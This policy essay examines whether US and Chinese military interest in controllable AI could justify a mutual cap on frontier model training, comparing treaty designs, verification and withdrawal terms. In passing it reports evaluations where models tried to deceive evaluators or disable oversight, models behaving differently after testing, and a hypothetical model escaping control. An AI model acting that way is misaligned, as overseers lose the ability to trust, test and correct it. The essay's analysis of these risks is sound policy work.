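A malfunction could also start a fight that neither government wanted. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ask what would happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collided with another's, or if an AI system launched a cyberattack on the wrong target. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), they argue that talks could help each side tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

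### How much control does the Pentagon require?

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Once switched on, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." If a weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area that commanders and operators intended, it must stop or ask for instructions. Operators need clear procedures for turning it off. Testers must look for unexpected behavior and show that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon to correct it.

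The directive is less strict than many people assume. Officials who worked on the 2023 version explained in War on the Rocks, an online magazine, that it doesn't ban any autonomous weapons and doesn't require a human to approve each use of force on the battlefield.

One Pentagon rule does apply to development. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and senior officials must approve them again before troops receive them. The Pentagon therefore accepts that doubts about control can be a reason not to build a weapon.

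But this review is a weak precedent for a training limit. Formal development begins only after engineers have matured the technology and reviewed a preliminary design, and by then they could already have trained the model inside the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and anything else that isn't a weapon system. A frontier model that analyzed intelligence or broke into foreign networks would therefore need no approval under it, although such a model seems more likely to escape control than the software in a drone. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat AI software that chooses targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would extend the review to more software, but not to general-purpose models that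 armed forces use for other work.

These rules may change, because on June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending.

Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires all AI in national security work to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." It defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that the memorandum puts the right emphasis on testing and control, and warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to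 happen." Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, saw more continuity than change.

However, the memorandum calls for the armed forces to have the most advanced models "without delay," and its stated aim is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. It also revoked the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance, which shows how easily a government can drop self-imposed rules.

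The memorandum also calls for control in a second sense, instructing agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American troops rely on, or alter it without the government's approval. The government raised the same concern in its dispute with Anthropic, and the concern is also a reason against a treaty with foreign inspectors.

### What does control mean in Beijing?

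China's government uses similar language. Its 2021 position paper on military AI warned of strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts, as Lonergan notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The position paper also called for weapons to stay under human control and for people to be able to stop them at any time. The army's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, has argued that AI should assist commanders without replacing their judgment.

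A position paper for foreign diplomats is only moderate evidence of what the army does. China also has a reason to talk about control that the United States lacks. The People's Liberation Army serves the Communist Party rather than the state, so AI that disobeyed officers would weaken the party's hold on the armed forces. Lonergan, who writes on American and Chinese security policy, observes that Beijing considers AI's dangers to the party and the regime as well as to international security.

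In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

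The party's fear for its authority could be a better basis for a training limit than generals' desire for reliable weapons. Generals mostly worry that a model will fail in battle, but party leaders also have to worry about a model that works well and is controlled by someone else, or by no one. That worry grows as models become more capable, so it gives leaders a reason to limit the most capable ones.

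But the party could respond to the same fear by supervising Chinese developers more closely and training models to be loyal to it. Neither would require the army to stop. The Qiushi essay is also about global governance, where China wants influence abroad, so it may exaggerate how worried the leadership is. It shows that party officials can now discuss extinction openly, but not that they would give up a military program to prevent it.

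### What have the two governments agreed?

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached the first understanding in November 2024, after a year of diplomacy, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Both armed forces gave up very little, since no general wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Perry World House remarks that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow AI launch decisions but have not formally committed to renouncing them. The 2024 statement also covered only the decision itself, so AI could still recommend targets or interpret the warning data a president would act on.

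In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The Chinese summary of the meeting affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control" but did not mention nuclear weapons or any other particular use.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements.

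China's account of the meeting is more general. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report doesn't mention military decisions or any agreement about them. Xi's words are consistent with Bessent's version but don't confirm it.

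*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent did not define "involved" or "major." A human might be involved by approving every strike, or by approving a plan and then letting a thousand drones choose their own targets. "Major" might cover an invasion but exclude the sinking of a patrol boat. On the looser readings, the United States could honor the understanding without changing Directive 3000.09.

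Bessent also said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" over who has the best AI, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Eleven days later, an internal Pentagon memo set deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would unite the department's drone efforts and begin operating by October 2027. Hegseth had proposed the command two months earlier, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Officials evidently see no conflict between keeping humans in charge and building many more autonomous weapons.

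The UN decision of November 21 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons involves many more countries. Experts have two years to draw up a text, according to The Science Diplomat, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

The experts will also have to define what they are regulating. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international talks have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Their definition will probably cover weapons that pick their own targets, so even a ban on developing such weapons would not apply to a general-purpose model until someone built it into one.

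These understandings therefore all concern how AI is used, so a government could comply with all of them while training the largest model in the world.

### Does a rule about use lead to a rule about training?

The best argument that the need for controllable AI gives rivals a reason to limit training is that a military loses little by not training a model it could never safely use. If commanders will accept only AI they can control, and nobody can show that a very capable model is controllable, the model will go unused and the money would be better spent on something else.

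The Pentagon's own standards partly support this argument. Under principles it adopted in 2020, an AI system should have "explicit, well-defined uses," and officials should test it within those uses. They can do that for software that steers a torpedo, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, so testers can't try everything it might do. It may also behave differently after a test than it did during one. Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, writes in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that American laboratories have published evaluations in which their models tried to deceive the evaluators or disable oversight. If officials applied the 2020 principles strictly, a much more capable model might never pass.

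But a military can have good reason to train a model even if it doubts the model will pass its tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model costs $1 billion to train and would be worth $20 billion to a military that could trust it, but nothing otherwise. Training is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 5%, so officials would have to be almost certain of failure before they stopped.

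Training is much harder to justify if it is dangerous. If training and testing the model also carry a 1% chance of an accident costing $1 trillion, the expected loss from accidents is $10 billion, and the chance of success would have to exceed 55%. This assumes, as safety advocates claim, that the danger begins during development. A general who rejects that claim will see no reason to hold off training the model to learn whether it works.

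### Could the same need justify more training?

Wanting controllable AI can lead a military to do more research on control while it keeps building AI, rather than to limit training. The White House memorandum directs agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable and controllable. It also sets out plans for secure computing facilities for "next-generation AI systems" and a range for testing military AI.

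Developers make AI models follow instructions largely through post-training, so an army that wanted to make a large existing model more obedient might exceed the post-training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The draft could allow extra training for safety, but this exception would be hard to police. Training that makes a model carry out orders more faithfully also makes it a better weapon, and an inspector who saw only the amount of computation could not tell whether the owner was seeking safety or military advantage.

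Advocates can answer that this research doesn't have to use the most capable models. Engineers could first learn to control models below the cap, and the treaty's members could raise the cap once the methods worked. That seems reasonable if the lessons from weaker models also apply to stronger ones. Safety advocates doubt that they will, because a more capable model may be better at hiding its faults. Advocates would take that doubt as a reason not to build the stronger model, but a defense ministry could argue that it has to build the model to learn how to control it.

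A size limit would also do little to prevent many of the failures that worry commanders. Software that mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile can be far too small for the limit to cover. Better sensors, testing and crew training would help more than a treaty on frontier models. The limit is meant to prevent a much rarer failure, the loss of control over a highly capable system. Officers with long experience of faulty weapons may assume that loss of control is the same problem on a larger scale, and that ordinary engineering will solve it.

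### Would a commander accept an imperfect system?

Military control of AI is a matter of degree. The Department of Defense wants designers to minimize failures, but defines this as reducing the danger of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives." It adds that this doesn't mean making the risk as low as possible by never attacking anything. Officials are likely to accept more risk if they think they are losing.

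The United States and the Soviet Union both loosened control over their nuclear weapons when they feared a surprise attack. President Eisenhower authorized some American commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could help a small crew in a bunker order a retaliatory launch after the country's leaders had died. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear war, but each accepted a greater risk of one to be sure it could strike back.

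The same pressure applies to autonomous weapons. An operator needs a radio link to stop a drone, and an enemy can jam that link. A drone that stops whenever it loses contact is safe but easy to defeat. If China's drones kept fighting when the United States jammed them, American commanders would probably want theirs to do the same.

This undermines the argument that an uncontrollable model is worthless. In the earlier example, suppose officials would use the model in an emergency even after it failed its tests, because the rival had one too. If that emergency use were worth $1 billion, it would cover the whole cost of training, even if the model had almost no chance of passing.

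A verified mutual limit would remove much of this emergency value, because neither side would need a dangerous model to match the other's. The need for controllable AI is therefore a better argument for a mutual limit than for one side stopping alone. The argument holds only if each government trusts the inspections, and only for models so hard to control that both would rather nobody had them. It would not apply to a slightly unreliable model that was good at finding submarines.

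### Do current proposals go as far as training?

Three recent proposals try to build on the shared interest in control, and none includes a cap on training.

*Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, which Beall published during the Beijing summit in May 2026, comes closest. Beall, who now heads an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network, wants a "competition floor." Below it, the two countries would cooperate on dangers that cross borders, which Beall limits to the weaponization of AI and runaway AI. Above it, the United States would tighten export controls and compete without restraint, including on models. Beall asked the two presidents to start with a single sentence acknowledging the shared risk and an official on each side to work out the details.

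The two levels may be hard to keep apart. If runaway AI is a real danger, it will come from the most capable models, the ones Beall wants the United States to develop as fast as it can. Officials who took the danger seriously might have to discuss how each side trains its models in order to reduce it. Beall doesn't propose such discussions, and a government could accept the whole plan without slowing its AI development.

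Stokes and Remler's proposal is more clearly about how AI is used. American and Chinese experts would first work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, then extend the talks to conventional weapons. Over time the two countries might agree on norms, perhaps based on an American framework for responsible military AI that 54 other countries support. Stokes and Remler see it as an advantage that these measures would avoid "unrealistic constraints on military-technological innovation." They expect critics to object that China breaks its promises, and answer that the talks are meant to encourage responsible behavior without constraining American capabilities. That answer works because the proposal requires so little, but it would not reassure anyone about a training cap, which would constrain both sides.

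Lonergan is the most explicit about the limits of such efforts. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan pointed out that the new dialogue and incident channel would not restrain innovation or change the balance of AI power, and had no enforcement or verification. Lonergan therefore regards them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental war. One example is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for how American and Soviet warships should behave when they met but did not limit how many ships either navy could build.

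A channel for reporting AI incidents to rivals could still affect what governments believe about training. If an army's model did not follow its operators' commands and the government told its rival, both would have some of the evidence they now lack about whether such models can be controlled. But the government would have to admit an embarrassing failure and perhaps reveal a secret program. A defense ministry whose model had briefly escaped would be tempted to report a software fault, if it reported anything, much as the Soviet Union lied about the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk.

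## Which terms would make a limit easier for militaries to accept?

Militaries would accept a training limit more readily if they could keep the models they already use, respond when a rival cheats, and withdraw in an emergency. But terms that make an agreement easier to accept usually make it weaker. An easy exit, for example, gives each side a reason to stay ready for an AI race. Designs that would barely restrict armed forces would also do the least to prevent a military from losing control of its own AI.

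### Six designs compared

The table's last column is about breakout, which means leaving or breaking an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond.

| Design | Danger it would reduce | What a military would give up | How a state could break out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent low cap with no exemption | Loss of control over new models, and an AI arms race | New general-purpose models, and much secrecy about its computing | Take back its monitored chips and train for weeks, with researchers who are out of practice |
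| Temporary mutual pause | The same dangers, until the pause ends | Some months or years of progress | Prepare during the pause and start first |
| High cap, with licensed runs above it under joint inspection | Reckless or secret training at the frontier | Secret frontier models | Train a forbidden model quickly, starting from a legal one that is nearly as strong |
| Ban on AI improving itself without human direction | A sudden jump in ability that nobody controls | Fully automated AI research | Remove the humans, perhaps without anyone outside noticing |
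| Cap with a defense exemption | Commercial racing, and misuse by criminals and terrorists | New models from commercial suppliers | No need to, since military training stays legal |
| Voluntary slowdown by companies | Some accidents at the companies that take part | Early access to some new models | Speed up at any time |

A military would lose little from a temporary pause if it expected to resume from the same position. But unless the agreement also stopped chip production, each side would accumulate chips during the pause. If each side's stock doubled every year, both could train a given model four times as fast after a two-year pause as before it.

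Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, comes closest to the licensing design. It would make AI research public so each country could see what the other was doing, and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Co-author Thomas Larsen wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of one year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would win China over with terms that Washington is likely to reject, such as access to American algorithms. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Friedman adds that a shared fear of AI doesn't determine who would inspect computing sites linked to the military.

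A narrower form of licensing could avoid publishing anyone's algorithms. Under the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the inspection agency would keep what it learned about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. This would suit a defense ministry that trusted the agency. Scher and colleagues would instead have their technical body pass everything it received to the United States and China, so that each could judge for itself. Their draft also says that no state will get access to another's models without permission. A ministry would want to know which of these two rules took priority for a classified model.

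A ban on AI improving itself would let a military train models of any size, but it would be hard to define. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points out that AI companies have for years used models for routine research, such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor with no human involved. As a middle course, Amodei would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Inspectors could check this only with access to a laboratory's internal records. A rule that only required human direction would be weaker still, because an officer could approve every step without understanding any of them.

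### What could armed forces keep?

Permission to keep running existing models is probably the most valuable concession in the draft by Scher and colleagues, because a military would lose no ability it had when it signed. But the chips that run existing models can also train new ones, so a state might break out of the agreement quickly, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. If members dismantled their AI chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but armed forces would lose the models they depend on.

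Limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips would be a compromise. A military could still run its models, but it would have to rewire its data centers before it could train a very large one. The rewiring would give rivals some warning, though probably weeks instead of years.

### How easy should it be to leave?

Like the ABM Treaty, the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues lets a state leave if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, but it requires 12 months' notice instead of six. Before leaving, the state must also hand over or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a condition that goes beyond what they found in earlier treaties. Other members could still use force against a state that had left if they had credible evidence that it was working on superintelligence.

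A defense ministry would find this exit almost useless. It would have to surrender the chips that run its existing models and those in its supercomputers. A country that left because of a military emergency would face that emergency with much less AI than if it had stayed. Its government would be more likely to break the agreement openly than to follow the exit procedure.

Scher and colleagues recognize that barriers to withdrawal may fail. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention a stronger barrier: switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chip clusters. The Pentagon would almost certainly refuse, since the White House already requires that no adversary be able to disable AI that American troops rely on.

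An easy exit, such as letting either side leave with its chips after six months, would give both sides reason to keep their training teams together and their next model designs ready. Each would also see the other preparing and prepare more. The agreement would still delay dangerous models, but the race that followed might be faster than the one it had stopped.

As a compromise, the agreement could require a departing state to give a year's notice and accept inspections during that year, but let it keep its chips. The limit would end for every other member on the same day as for the departing state, so leaving would give it no legal head start. Militaries would find this much easier to accept than surrendering their chips, but the agreement could do nothing to prevent a race after the year ended.

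### What could a state do about a violation?

A military would be more willing to give up a capability if it could act when a rival cheated. Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets a member take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that anyone is working toward superintelligence in breach of the limits. The member should normally start with measures such as sanctions, but as a last resort it may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a facility. It must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation.

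A right to strike data centers would apply to both countries, so the Pentagon would gain legal support for striking a Chinese one but would have to agree in advance that China might be justified in striking an American one. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither Iran nor Iraq could do comparable damage to the United States in return. Nuclear powers would find it hard to believe each other's promises not to retaliate.

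The draft also has a gentler procedure, under which a state accused by another member must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the agreement's Executive Council then calls for an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors could arrive in about a week if the council acted at once. A site the size of China's Horinger campus would need about two weeks for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but only three and a half hours for one of 10²⁴. The procedure might interrupt a run on the scale of today's strongest models, but it would be far too slow to stop one just above the draft's ceiling.

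The inspection rules have a larger gap. The council must approve these inspections by consensus, and it would begin with only the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own bases. Such a veto may be necessary to get either military to agree, but it would make inspections least useful for secret military programs, where rivals would need them most. A rival whose request was vetoed would have to rely on its spies or threaten force. The treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* needs only a majority of its 15-member council, which would make inspections more credible but the treaty harder for a superpower to sign.

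### Should the limit change over time?

Regular reviews would reassure a military that it wouldn't be permanently bound by one group's guess about a safe threshold. Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years. Between conferences, a technical body would test models that members had trained within the limits, and could change the thresholds unless the Executive Council objected.

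The power to object protects each military from a sudden tightening of the cap. But if the two governments disagreed about lowering it, the cap would stay the same and restrict less as algorithms improved. The ban on research is supposed to prevent those improvements, but if it failed, a government that liked the results could refuse to lower the cap.

Reviews that might raise the cap could also shorten breakout time, because a defense ministry that expected a higher limit in three years would have reason to design larger models and collect chips in advance.

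### Could states enter the agreement in stages?

Scher and colleagues describe a route to their agreement in six stages, which they present as one possible path and not as a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders promise to avoid certain uses of AI, and their governments begin research on verification.
2. The two governments set up secure channels, give each other advance notice of major training runs, and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems.
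3. They negotiate the training cap and test ways of checking how chips are being used.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The plan would let armed forces train whatever they liked until its fourth stage, which is its main attraction for them but also its main drawback. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that delay would make a later cap harder to check, because chips would spread and governments would have time to build secret facilities. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* advises against taking smaller steps first, and its treaty would give members only 120 days to gather their large chip clusters into monitored sites.

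The stages would also require militaries to reveal secrets early. The annual reports in the second stage would leave out the models themselves but cover each system's purpose and abilities, the hardware it ran on, and the locations of data centers. A defense ministry would have to tell its rival all this before the rival had limited anything. It would probably find it easier to start by giving advance notice of training runs, and to describe its systems only once both sides were close to a deal.

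In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project prefers the reverse order. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American development would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The plan begins with a one-sided step, and the Pentagon's AI chief has already rejected "unilateral disarmament." How much of its lead the United States lost would depend on how long the talks took. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States stopped alone.

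### Would a slowdown by companies reach military programs?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) started that month's debate by proposing that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He said this did not mean halting training. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, according to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026).

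Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has since delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Lifland's modeling suggests that the training delay alone would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it from now on, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

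A slowdown by companies would affect the Pentagon indirectly, by delaying the models it buys. But Anthropic's 14-day rule applies only to AI research, so an intelligence agency could use a new model for cyber operations on the first day. In June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentioned reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations.

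A voluntary slowdown would not bind government laboratories, suppliers that declined to join, or Chinese companies. If only one company slowed down, the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, as it did in its dispute with Anthropic. In the November essay, Amodei proposes a law that would bind all frontier AI companies and let the government block training runs that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies could not opt out of such a law, but the government would have to decide whether to block work that its own armed forces wanted, and Congress could exempt classified contracts.

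Outside evaluators would also have less influence over a military. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. The problem would be worse in a defense ministry, where evaluators would need security clearances from the government whose work they were judging.

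These proposals do not cover China's armed forces. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," and wants the United States to seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This argument may persuade American officials to tolerate a modest slowdown, but it gives Chinese generals no reason to accept one.

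*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes what even a slowdown by companies would require. The companies would have to agree on what to slow, such as the growth of models' abilities or the share of computing power that goes to research, and they would need a way to check compliance. The government would then have to remove legal obstacles such as antitrust rules, make the standard binding and extend it abroad. Neither Trump nor the Chinese government has supported the idea, though Singer thinks Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies see dangerous behavior in their own models.

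### Should talks begin with limits at all?

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that talks should begin with technical cooperation, not limits. Experts from both governments would regularly exchange methods for testing models and reducing a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, help with making biological weapons, and failures that damage critical infrastructure. Export controls would stay off the agenda, and the two sides would not trade concessions. They therefore reject McGuire's goal of modest limits on both countries' AI, and they think even industry analyst Paul Triolo's proposal to define red lines for military and cyber uses is too ambitious for now.

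One proposed model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons by the United States and China. Each country wanted to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions for its own reasons, and neither made its policy depend on the other's.

Defense ministries could easily accept talks on these terms because they would give up nothing they valued. For the same reason, the talks could not produce a training limit unless the governments later changed the terms. A military that wants better models will hold back only if its rival does too, and MacCarthy and Schonander rule out such bargains. The talks could still change what each government believes about the risk. If Chinese and American experts tested similar models and found the same failures of control, both governments might come to think the risk high enough to justify a reciprocal deal.

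MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines only after a gradual process had restored some trust. Scher and colleagues think the world may not have time for that. The first stage of their plan is nearly as modest, but the second goes further by requiring the American and Chinese governments to start describing their most consequential AI systems to each other.
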